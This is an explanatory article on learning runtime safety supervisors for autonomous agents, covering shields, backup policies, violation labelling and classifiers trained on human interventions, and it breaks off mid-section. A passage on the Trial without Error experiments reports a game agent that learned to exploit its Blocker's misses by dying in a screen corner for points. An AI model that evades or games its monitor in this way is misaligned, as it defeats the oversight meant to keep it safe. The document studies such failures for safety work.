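# Learning runtime safety supervisors from recorded violations and learned world models

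## What a safety supervisor does and how it can fail

A safety supervisor is a program that checks each action an autonomous agent proposes at runtime and either accepts or refuses it. If it refuses, a simpler controller called the backup policy takes over. The agent may be a robot arm, a car, software that edits files, or a human pilot. Several research communities developed the idea independently and gave it different names. Control engineers call it a safety filter or run time assurance, while researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error against a reward, call it a shield.

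F-16 fighters carry one such supervisor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Only the supervisor and its backup have to be proven safe, whether a pilot or a neural network is flying, and a more complex agent does not make that proof harder.

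That proof normally starts from a mathematical model of the environment. Engineers have a good model for an aircraft but not for a cluttered kitchen, where they have to learn the supervisor from data. They can train it on records of past violations, or fit a model to observations and bound the model's errors by assuming that the world changes smoothly. Both methods use concepts from supervisors that have a known model.

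### The cart and the wall

The state x is a list of quantities, such as position and speed, that is enough to predict what happens next. An action u is whatever the agent can set at each decision, such as throttle or brake. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the state f(x, u) that follows when the system takes action u in state x. The supervisor is a function that maps each pair (x, u) to accept or refuse. The system executes u if the supervisor accepts it, and otherwise executes π_b(x), the backup policy's action in x.

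*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety supervisor into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when an action fails the check. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback, which can make the motion jerky when the agent keeps moving towards the safety limit. Some filters therefore solve a small optimisation problem at each step and execute the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Switching is easier to reason about, but both approaches require the same judgement about which actions to refuse.

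A violation is an event that the safety requirement forbids. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 4 m/s, and the requirement is that it must not hit the wall. Full braking slows the cart by 2 m/s every second. A cart with speed v and deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so this one needs 16/4 = 4 m. If it is 3 m from the wall, no violation has occurred yet, and a camera would show the cart on clear floor. But even with the brakes fully on, it will cover those 3 m in one second and hit the wall at 2 m/s.

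A state is unrecoverable when no violation has occurred yet but the backup policy can no longer prevent one. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not yet collided but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The terms used in the literature can mislead. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "unsafe" for states in which the violation has already occurred and "dangerous" for states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding one.

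An unsafe action either causes a violation or leads to an unrecoverable state. If the cart's agent decides every half second, coasting at 4 m/s covers 2 m per decision. Coasting from 7 m away leaves the cart 5 m from the wall, with enough room to stop, but coasting again leaves it at 3 m, which is too close to stop. The unsafe action is therefore coasting at 5 m, a second and a half before the impact, when the cart could still have stopped with a metre to spare. A supervisor that refused only actions that immediately cause a collision would let the cart coast until it was 2 m from the wall, when braking could no longer prevent the crash.

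### Misses and needless refusals

A supervisor can be wrong in two ways. A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe action that it accepts, such as coasting at 5 m. A false positive, or needless refusal, is a safe action that it refuses, such as coasting at 7 m or 70 m.

Either error is easy to eliminate if the other does not matter. A supervisor that refuses every action never lets an unsafe one through, but the cart never moves. Accepting every action avoids needless refusals but provides no protection. Overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure because it can hide this failure. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe, a supervisor that accepts all 1,000 is right 99% of the time but misses all 10 unsafe actions. A useful evaluation needs both the share of unsafe actions that the supervisor accepts and the share of safe actions that it refuses.

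Missing a violation usually does more harm than refusing a safe action, which tempts designers to build supervisors that refuse whenever in doubt. But too many refusals can keep a robot from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall early social robots that froze in the presence of people, and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge that met their safety criteria. Könighofer and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated delivery drone that had to fly past buildings in gusty wind. They allowed the drone a crash risk of 0, 3 or 5% over the next 20 steps. Violations fell as the limit got stricter, but with the zero limit the drone took a long detour around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With the two looser limits, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster than with no shield. The experimenters used a grid world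 and wrote the wind model themselves, so the percentages do not transfer to real drones, but the trade-off between safety and performance does.

### Computing the supervisor from a given model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the whole supervisor before the agent takes its first step. They need the safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at which time. They also need an abstraction of the environment, which consists of a finite set of situations and all the possible outcomes of each action in each situation.

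They build a game from these. In each round, the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the play ever reaches a violation. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield accepts an action only if every possible resulting state is in that region.

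Könighofer and colleagues explain how to find the region by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of violations and adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. It repeats this step until a pass adds nothing new. The states left outside the set form the winning region. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the game. For the cart, the first pass adds states right in front of the wall. Later passes move the boundary back to roughly 4 m at a speed of 4 m/s, depending on how finely the abstraction divides the track.

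Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litres per second. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres. As with the cart at 5 m, the supervisor blocks the action while the state still looks safe.

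They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction. For every action it refuses, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action would carry a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. The real environment may be safer than that one, so a coarse abstraction will still produce many needless refusals. For example, the shield refuses to open the valve at 94 litres, but opening it is harmless if the real valve never lets in more than 1 litre per second.

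The abstraction can be inexact as long as it is cautious, meaning that it covers everything the environment can do. But someone has to write it, and the guarantee covers only what that person knew to include. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision" and still do nothing about a vision system that mistakes an obstacle for open road. Size is also a limit, because current tools handle models with billions of states and real applications may need far more.

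### Simulating the backup before accepting

For a robot with many joints in a room it has never entered, listing all states in advance is hopeless. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, skips the list and checks only the situation at hand. At every decision the supervisor does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one step, which gives x′ = f(x, u).
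2. From x′, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Accept u if the simulated run reaches a resting state without a violation on the way. Refuse if a violation comes first or if the N steps run out.

In a resting state, the backup can hold the system safely indefinitely. For the cart, the resting state is standing still and the backup is full braking. At 7 m, the simulated cart coasts to 5 m, brakes, and stops 1 m short of the wall, so the supervisor accepts. At 5 m, the simulated cart coasts to 3 m, brakes, and crashes, so the supervisor refuses and the real cart brakes.

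A state is recoverable if the backup policy, started there, reaches a resting state within the allowed steps without a violation. The recoverable set R contains all such states. Bastani's safety proof needs only two cases to show that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

Suppose the present state x is in R. If the supervisor accepts the proposed action, it has checked by simulation that the next state is in R. If it refuses, the backup acts. Because x is in R, the backup's run from x ends at rest without a violation. The next state is the second state of that run, and the rest of the run also ends at rest without a violation, so the next state is in R. (If the system is already at rest, the backup keeps it at rest.) The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the system stays in R and, since no state in R is a violation, never reaches one.

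The cart 5 m from the wall has 1 m to spare. After half a second of braking, it is 3.25 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. It needs 2.25 m to stop from that speed, so it still has 1 m to spare.

This argument makes no assumptions about the agent, so the method works for any agent, however erratic. It does require that the system starts in R, that f is right, and that the backup does in reality what it did in the simulation. Refusing proposals is therefore not enough to ensure safety. With the cart at 3 m, a supervisor can correctly refuse every proposal and the cart will still hit the wall. Outside the region where safety is assured, Könighofer and colleagues can only recommend a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available.

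*Human-AI Safety* (2024) states that any backup will do, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether it will succeed. A poor backup just shrinks the set of states in which the system may operate. If the cart's brakes managed only 1 m/s², the cart would need 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, and the supervisor would have to refuse coasting within 10 m of the wall instead of 6 m. So whether an action counts as unsafe depends on the backup as well as on the world.

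Bastani trained an agent in simulation to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole on it within 0.15 radians of upright. Training runs lasted 200 steps and test runs lasted 1,000. In the longer runs, almost none of the states the agent visited were safe without a shield, but all were safe with one. A simpler shield, whose backup could hold the pole near rest but could not bring a moving cart back to rest, was just as safe, but the cart barely moved. In 200-step runs, the agent was perfectly safe even without a shield, so adding one only reduced the distance it travelled. The shield had access to the simulator's own dynamics, so the experiment tests the method's logic but not the effect of errors in f.

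A backup that can only stop the agent also limits what it can achieve, since an agent that halts in front of an obstacle has not got round it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the recoverability check but, when an action is refused, first searches for one that makes progress while staying in the recoverable set. It uses the plain backup if the search fails. Across 13 benchmarks, the trained agents triggered the shield 76% less often than with ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% higher returns. The crude backup was evidently responsible for much of the performance that the older method lost in keeping agents safe.

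### When nobody can supply the model

Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and Alshiekh and colleagues assume that someone has already constructed a correct abstraction. If these assumptions are false, the proofs still hold for the modeled system, but not necessarily for the real one. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system deviates significantly from it. Suppose the floor is wet, so the cart brakes at 1 m/s² while the supervisor still calculates with 2 m/s². At 7 m the supervisor accepts coasting, and its arithmetic is correct for the braking rate it uses. The cart then arrives at 5 m, needs 8 m to stop, and crashes.

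In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues name partly unknown dynamics as one of the main challenges for runtime enforcement, because they make it impossible to say exactly which actions are unsafe. The researchers expect that enforcement may have to rely on models identified from data.

The first learned approach replaces f with recorded state-action pairs, each labelled safe or unsafe. In the simplest case, the supervisor is a table of known mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, 2022) considers agents that start with no knowledge of which pairs are catastrophic and share such a table, so that none of them repeats another's mistakes. An agent still has to make each mistake once. The records also do not come with correct labels. A crash log shows contact with the wall, but the action to blame was coasting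 at 5 m, a second and a half earlier, which looked no different from the harmless coasting at 7 m.

The second route keeps the recoverability check but replaces f with a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Its predictions will be somewhat off, so the supervisor needs a safety margin. For example, if the predicted stopping point may be wrong by half a metre, the cart must be able to stop half a metre earlier. The size of the error cannot be determined from data alone, because the data covers only some states and the cart will pass through others in between. One therefore assumes that similar states and actions have similar outcomes, with a Lipschitz constant specifying how similar. This assumption is reasonable for a cart on the open floor, but much less reasonable at the wall, where a few centimetres separate a clean stop from a crash.

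## Labelling the actions that led to recorded violations

To train a supervisor on past violations, someone has to label each logged action as safe or unsafe, and the action that caused a violation may have come many steps earlier. Shperberg illustrates this with a chain of states s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ, where only sₙ is a violation. The agent has two actions, and in every state before sₙ both lead to the next state. The agent therefore can't avoid the violation once it reaches s₁, so the mistake was the action that led into s₁. The action taken in sₙ₋₁ is easier to detect because it immediately precedes the violation, but the other action would have had the same result.

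Suppose a table of known mistakes stores only the last step before a violation. On the next visit to sₙ₋₁, the supervisor blocks the stored action, the agent takes the other one, and the violation happens again. Once the table holds both actions, the backup policy takes over, but it has no better action available.

For the cart at 4 m/s, the chain begins 3 m from the wall, where braking no longer prevents the crash. The action that led into the chain is coasting at 5 m. Shperberg's experiments avoid the problem by giving the agent the correct label after every action, but outside an experiment somebody has to work out the labels.

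### Finding the action to blame

With a simulator, one can work backward through the run, restarting from each logged state, until some sequence of actions avoids the violation. The action logged in that state is the one to blame. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, define a state as irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. For a supervisor, though, an escape counts only if its own backup can carry it out. Suppose the simulated cart can swerve around the wall from 3 m, but the backup can only brake and cannot stop in time. The search labels coasting at 5 m as safe, so a supervisor trained on that label accepts the action and the cart hits the wall, which is a miss. If the search instead overlooks an escape the backup would have found, the supervisor learns to refuse actions needlessly.

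Running the backup policy once after each logged action removes this mismatch. This applies Bastani's recoverability check to old actions. A simulator too slow to use at every decision can do these runs overnight, or they can be done without a simulator on a test track with a foam wall. But the accuracy of the labels depends on how closely the test matches the real system. If the simulated brakes are too strong, or the real ones wear out later, some unsafe actions will have safe labels and the supervisor will miss them. Simulated brakes that are too weak cause needless refusals, as does a time limit that ends the run before the backup policy has brought the vehicle to rest.

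If violations are rare, experts can also investigate them, as they already do for aviation accidents and crashes of automated cars. Shperberg hopes that the experts will produce rules covering a whole family of mistakes. Annotators of software agents work similarly. In *CodeTracer* (2026), they start from a failed test and repeatedly ask which earlier decision led to the error, until they find no mistake in the preceding steps.

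Investigators tend to look for the origin of an accident, which may come well before the last chance to prevent it. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a guide to auditing AI search agents, defines the critical step as the earliest decision that set up the failure and that, if corrected, would have left a correct outcome possible. It tells auditors not to pick later repetitions. For the cart, this rule might pick the decision to speed up to 4 m/s when the wall was still 20 m away. Marking that action unsafe leads to needless refusals, since the cart could easily have stopped. If it is the only action marked, coasting 5 m from the wall is treated as safe, and the supervisor misses it.

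In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to mark three steps separately in each harmful run of a software agent: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. They treat every step from the first mark to the last as a reason to intervene. Their monitor learns to ask a question early in this interval and to block the action at its end. If the language model marked a step that looks suspicious only in hindsight, the interval would start too early and cause needless interventions.

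### Labelling a fixed window

The easiest method marks the last few actions before each violation as unsafe and everything else as safe. It relies on the assumption, which Thomas and colleagues state explicitly, that a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state. Marking all actions in a slightly longer window as unsafe catches every unsafe action but also mislabels some safe ones.

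The cart example shows why a single window length rarely works. The cart's stopping distance is v²/(2b), so if it coasts, it reaches the wall v/(2b) seconds after passing the point of no return. With b = 2 m/s², that is one second at 4 m/s and two seconds at 8 m/s. A one-second window therefore causes misses at 8 m/s, and a two-second window causes needless refusals at 4 m/s.

Crash recorders in US cars save a fixed window of five seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, describes a Virginia Tech study of whether this is long enough. The recording began too late to show the driver starting to steer away in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. Whatever made the driver steer must usually have happened even earlier. The researchers found that 20 seconds would cover drivers' actions in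 90% of cases. The median time needed was 3.2 seconds for drifting out of a lane, but at least 12.6 seconds for approaching and crossing an intersection. The rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delays it, phasing it in from September 2028 to September 2031.

### Using human interventions as labels

Methods that start from a violation need recorded violations to learn from. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, object that failures of a deployed robot can be catastrophic, so collecting them as training data undermines the safety the data is meant to provide. They instead have a person watch the robot and take over when something looks wrong, and they label the states just before each takeover as failures, so the robot doesn't have to fail to produce training data.

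Their system compresses camera images and joint readings into a latent state, and a world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A classifier then labels each state as failure, normal operation or human control. At run time the system simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It calls for a person as backup if these futures look unlike the training data, or if it has predicted failure in five of the last ten states.

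Liu and colleagues compared the system with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that learns a risk score from robot runs that include failures, keeping the number of interventions the same. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its human helper, working with a real arm, completed 92.5% of attempts to pack coffee pods, compared with 57.5% with ThriftyDAgger, and 82.9% of attempts at gear assembly, compared with 70%. In simulation, they completed 100% of attempts at nut assembly, compared with 88.1%, and 98.7% of attempts at threading, compared with 77.5%.

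These figures include the person's help, so they show that the calls came at useful moments but not how many hazards the monitor missed. In a separate test, a person watched every run and the experimenters compared the monitor's predictions with the moments of intervention. Steps flagged by both the monitor and the person made up only 21 to 32% of the steps flagged by either, compared with 8 to 20% for the best rival on each task. The person's judgement also provided the training labels, so a hazard that the person never notices counts as safe in both training and testing. Only one person took part per task, and the tasks were slow, with mistakes that are easy to undo. The first round also needed constant human supervision, so collecting data is still dangerous to a degree that depends on how alert the supervisor is.

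People often react late. Suppose someone grabs the cart's controls at 3 m. Marking the preceding action as unsafe correctly labels the coasting at 5 m. If they react half a second later, the same rule marks the action at 3 m instead and labels coasting at 5 m as safe. Many of the corrections in the dataset of *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) came very late.

Widening the window does not solve this. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained simulated cars on human takeovers and found that marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, because many of them were harmless. They also tried leaving part of the window unlabelled and marking only states outside it as good. On the highway, every car trained this way eventually crashed or left its proper lanes. Their own method asks people afterwards to rate,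 on a four-point scale, how late they took over. It then learns a penalty for each action, so that a stretch of driving that provoked a takeover has a higher total penalty than one that did not, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the first stretch. Comparing many stretches shows which actions they have in common. The failure rate was 34% with this method, against 85% for cars that only imitated the corrections, but it rose to 58% when the ratings were rough. Zhu and colleagues trained driving policies rather than supervisors, but a supervisor would inherit the same labelling errors.

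People's expectations of a robot also affect whether they step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes. When the robot was on course to succeed in only 25% of trials, people failed to correct 11.3% of its coming mistakes and corrected 2% of the placements that would have succeeded. When it was on course to succeed in 75%, they missed 2.8% of mistakes and interrupted 9.8% of good placements. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people give a clumsy robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a competent one to a higher standard. If so, a supervisor trained on labels collected early in a robot's training would mostly miss mistakes, while one trained on later labels would mostly refuse good actions. The mistakes in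 this study were harmless, and people may be less patient with a robot that could hurt someone.

Effort also affects when people intervene. *MILE* (2025) assumes they do so only if their own action would be better than the robot's expected one by enough to justify the trouble. An intervention need not indicate danger, either. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when the robot had stalled, and a supervisor trained on those interventions would learn to refuse harmless hesitation. The participants' action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, so it is risky to label everything a human does as safe.

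Later work has mostly gone back to using failures. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a visual detector on successful and failed robot runs before predicting the risk of a proposed action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that detects failures as they occur, and notes that guaranteeing its detection would require calibrating it on both successful and failed runs. Zhu and colleagues added unsupervised runs, whose crashes needed no human labelling, and reduced the failure rate from 50% to 34%. Those crashes were harmless because they happened in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues' objection remains strong for real machines that can hurt someone.

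### Random outcomes and unrecorded causes

So far, the same action in the same state has always had the same result. Suppose instead that in one run in 50, a gust pushes the cart far enough forward to use up its spare metre. Coasting at 7 m then has a 2% chance of ending in a crash, so labelling by outcome marks the same action unsafe in some runs and safe in others. Someone who repeats it 50 times still has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no crash and marking it safe.

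*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) takes the strictest approach. It works backwards from the violations and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance, however small, of leading to a state already marked. This avoids misses if the list of possible outcomes is complete, but it forbids nearly every action when almost any outcome is possible. Shperberg suggests scoring an action by its average result over the worst share of outcomes. If that share is 5% and 2% of runs crash, the crashes make up 40% of the outcomes being averaged, compared with 2% in an average over all runs. Someone still has to choose the share and the acceptable score.

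When the log omits the cause of a violation, the violation looks like chance. If the log records only position and speed, coasting at 7 m looks the same on a wet floor as on a dry one. A supervisor trained on both must either refuse needlessly on dry floors or miss violations on wet ones. Car crash recorders have the same limitation. They can store speed, braking and steering, but NHTSA notes that investigators need separate information about the road and signals to reconstruct how a driver ran a red light. The annotators in *CodeTracer* check for causes in the environment where the agent ran. If a setup step failed because of a network timeout, they blame the agent only if it could have avoided the problem. This check prevents some needless refusals, but it is possible only while the environment still exists.

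### What the logs leave out

Correct labels do not help with hazards that nobody has encountered. Shperberg tested the table of mistakes in a grid world where about 94% of episodes contained no lava. There were 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, so no log could cover more than the most common ones. By design, each arrangement counted as a separate mistake, and experience with one did not help with another. Real hazards usually have more in common, but a table still accepts every action it does not contain.

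Near misses are often absent too. Car recorders permanently store data only after a sufficiently severe event, such as one that sets off an airbag, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing leaves no record. A log that stores everything includes near misses, but labelling by outcome marks every action in them as safe.

Logs also cover only the situations that arose under the policy that produced them. If the old policy never drove the cart faster than 4 m/s, the logs contain no examples at 8 m/s, where the cart needs 16 m to stop. A classifier trained on these labels has to extrapolate to the higher speed. If a supervisor was already in service, the logs are also missing the outcomes of the actions it blocked.

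Gu and colleagues fill some of the gaps by using language models to write invented examples of violation types that are rare in the logs or that the monitor often gets wrong. The models also write a harmless version of each example that differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. This helps only with types of violation that someone has already thought of.

### Three runs of the cart, labelled in two ways

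In each of these runs, the cart starts 9 m from a wall or closed door at 4 m/s and chooses an action every half second. In run A the floor is dry, and the cart coasts until it is 3 m from the wall, then brakes and crashes. In run B the floor is dry, and the cart coasts towards a closed door, which a worker happens to open when the cart is 1 m away. In run C the floor is wet, which halves the cart's deceleration under braking to 1 m/s², and the cart brakes from 5 m away and crashes. The log does not record whether the floor is wet or dry.

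One method marks the last two decisions before a crash as unsafe. The other simulates the backup after each action, assuming dry-floor brakes.

| Run | Coasting at | Correct label | Last two decisions | Simulated backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 m, 7 m | safe | safe | safe |
| A | 5 m | unsafe | **safe** | unsafe |
| B | 9 m, 7 m | safe | safe | safe |
| B | 5 m, 3 m | unsafe | **safe** | unsafe |
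| C | 9 m, 7 m | unsafe | **safe** | **safe** |

The two-decision window marks every unsafe coasting decision as safe. In run A the last two decisions were both to brake, so the window marks braking as unsafe and the coasting that caused the crash as safe. A window of three decisions would also mark that coasting as unsafe. Run C needs a window of six, because coasting at 9 m already left the cart too little room to stop, but a window that long would also mark the harmless coasting at 9 m and 7 m in run A as unsafe. No window length helps with run B, because it has no crash to count back from.

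The simulated backup labels runs A and B correctly but wrongly marks both coasting decisions in run C as safe. Repeating the simulation with wet-floor brakes corrects run C, but marks coasting at 9 m and 7 m as unsafe in the two dry runs. To label all three runs correctly, the simulation would need information about which floors were wet.

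## Training a supervisor on recorded violations

Shperberg turns the table of known mistakes into a supervisor with one rule. If T is the table and S the supervisor, then for an action a in state s:

S(s, a) = 0 (refuse) if the pair (s, a) is in T

S(s, a) = 1 (accept) otherwise

When the table rules out an action, the agent chooses among the others in the same proportions as before. Suppose the agent would otherwise coast 60% of the time, brake gently 30% and brake hard 10%. If the table rules out coasting, it brakes gently 75% of the time and hard 25%.

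### What a table guarantees

The table guarantees that no agent repeats a stored mistake. If the labels are correct, it also causes no needless refusals, because it refuses only actions that have already proved unsafe. Neither property depends on the agent's task, so a cart that learns a new route can keep using the same table. The operator can also check a new agent against the table before deploying it.

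The table grows with every mistake, which slows lookups. Shperberg suggests dropping entries that rarely come up, since a skilled agent seldom returns to the situations where it made its early mistakes, but the guarantee then no longer covers those entries. A Bloom filter saves memory without this loss. It is a fixed row of bits, initially all 0. To store a pair, several hash functions each convert it into a position in the row, and the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1. The supervisor refuses an action if all the bits for its pair are 1.

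A stored pair always meets this condition, so the supervisor never misses a recorded mistake. But if other entries happen to have set all the bits of a safe pair, the supervisor refuses that pair needlessly. With ten bits per stored pair and seven hash functions, this affects about 0.8% of the pairs that are not stored. Nobody can remove a wrongly labelled entry, because clearing its bits could erase other entries.

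Continuous quantities are a more serious problem than memory. If coasting at 5.000 m caused a crash, the table still has no entry for a cart at 5.003 m. Rounding the measurements helps a cart described by a position and a speed. But a robot arm with seven joints, each described by an angle and a speed, has 10²⁸ possible states even if every quantity takes only 100 values, so the arm will almost never return to a recorded state.

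### The ShieldPPO experiments

Shperberg added the table to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the result ShieldPPO. The test used the grid world with rare lava described earlier. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode. It could not see the lava, but it received a code for the arrangement it faced. Shperberg compared ShieldPPO with plain PPO and three algorithms that limit or penalise risk during learning, and averaged the results over five runs.

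Only ShieldPPO converged to the best possible policy, though constrained policy optimization came close. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because it hardly moved. Plain PPO also learned to stand still in most runs. Shperberg conjectures that PPO repeatedly received the large penalty for the same mistakes until it stopped moving, while ShieldPPO received it only once for each common mistake. Every algorithm except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

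Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. Agents without tables never reached it. In a harder version, the goal could be in any of three corners and each tile had a 0.5% chance of lava. ShieldPPO learned to reach the goal after 30,000 steps on average, while all the other algorithms ended up standing still.

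This setting suits a table unusually well, because the states are discrete and a few lava arrangements account for most of the danger. A classifier would have had no advantage, because the labels are perfect and there is no way to generalise between arrangements. The experiments make a good case for never repeating a mistake, but they provide little evidence of how well a table would work on a robot.

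### A classifier that generalises

A classifier replaces the table with a function S_θ(s, a), usually a neural network, that estimates the probability that an action is safe. The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = − (average of log S_θ(s, a) over safe pairs) − (average of log(1 − S_θ(s, a)) over unsafe pairs).

The formula in Shperberg lacks the minus signs, so minimising it as written would favour wrong answers. An unsafe action adds 4.6 to its average if the classifier rates it 99% safe, 0.7 if it rates it 50% safe, and 0.01 if it rates it 1% safe. The loss is therefore largest when the classifier confidently rates an unsafe action as safe.

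The classifier stays the same size however many mistakes it learns from, and it can refuse coasting at 5.003 m because the situation resembles one at 5.000 m. Shperberg's formula counts every pair outside the table as safe, including pairs that no agent has tried, so training pushes the classifier to accept them even though they may be unsafe. Using only actions with known outcomes as safe examples avoids this.

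The formula averages safe and unsafe pairs separately, so both groups count equally however rare violations are. In a plain average over all records, 10 unsafe actions among 1,000 would get only 1% of the weight. Suppose the classifier cannot tell certain situations apart, and 5% of the actions in them are unsafe. Trained on the plain average, it rates all these actions 95% safe, and a supervisor with a cut-off of 50% accepts them. Balancing the two groups makes each unsafe record count 99 times as much as a safe one. The rating then drops to 0.95/(0.95 + 99 × 0.05), or 16%, and the supervisor refuses all the actions, including the 95% that are safe.

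Keeping the plain average and raising the cut-off to 99% would lead to the same decisions. In this idealised case, weighting produces fewer misses and more needless refusals, but it does not make the classifier better at telling safe from unsafe, which takes more examples or better inputs. Conformal calibration on held-out examples can set the cut-off.

Unlike a table, a classifier can stop rejecting a recorded mistake after it is retrained. Suppose a crude classifier uses only the distance to the wall and rejects coasting below some limit. After a cart crashes because it coasted at 4 m/s when it was 5 m from the wall, training sets the limit at 6 m. The log then gains 200 records of a cart coasting safely at 2 m/s, between 3 and 5 m from the wall. A limit of 6 m gets all 200 wrong, whereas a limit of 3 m gets only the old crash wrong. Retraining to minimize the unweighted average error therefore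 moves the limit to 3 m, and the supervisor again accepts coasting at 4 m/s when the cart is 5 m from the wall. Adding speed as an input would solve the problem here, but with camera images it is much harder to know which input is missing.

A hybrid supervisor accepts an action only if the table does not contain it and the classifier rates it safe enough. This guarantees that recorded mistakes are not repeated and keeps the classifier's ability to generalise, but it also keeps the classifier's needless refusals. Shperberg proposes the hybrid but tests only the table. In continuous spaces the hybrid would hardly improve on the classifier, because actions would almost never match an entry in the table. There the table may be more useful for testing the classifier. After each retraining, the operator can run the classifier on every recorded mistake and withhold it from use if it accepts any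 of them.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a new agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions from the game images. The Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

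The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The supervised agents caused no catastrophes in either game, while unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand in each. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could still avert at the last moment, so the experiment leaves out mistakes that cause a crash much later, such as coasting at 5 m.

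The Blocker did worse in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can earn extra points in this game by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers presume the Blocker failed because that position in the corner looks so different from others.

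They then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths by 95%, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame (compared with 0.005 without supervision), but did not eliminate them. The agent gained points whenever the Blocker missed a deadly action, so its ordinary learning led it to find more misses. Testing the Blocker on held-out frames from the first few hours could not have revealed this, because the agent had not yet found the corner.

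Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for catastrophes without blocking them, and it never stopped causing them. To find out why, they counted the forbidden moves that a supervised agent attempted in Pong after it had mastered the game. It attempted about one every 80 episodes, but none once they froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. Continued training had been overwriting what the agent had learned about the catastrophe, which is a good reason to keep the supervisor separate from an agent that is still learning.

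The human labour is also a problem, because examples for training the supervisor take longer to collect as the agent's behaviour improves. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. At first, one observation in 166 was an example, and at 0.8 seconds per observation the person collected enough in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

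### Estimating the risk of a later violation

The classifiers above need a label for each action. A safety critic needs only a record of when violations occurred, and training spreads the blame to earlier actions. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use this equation:

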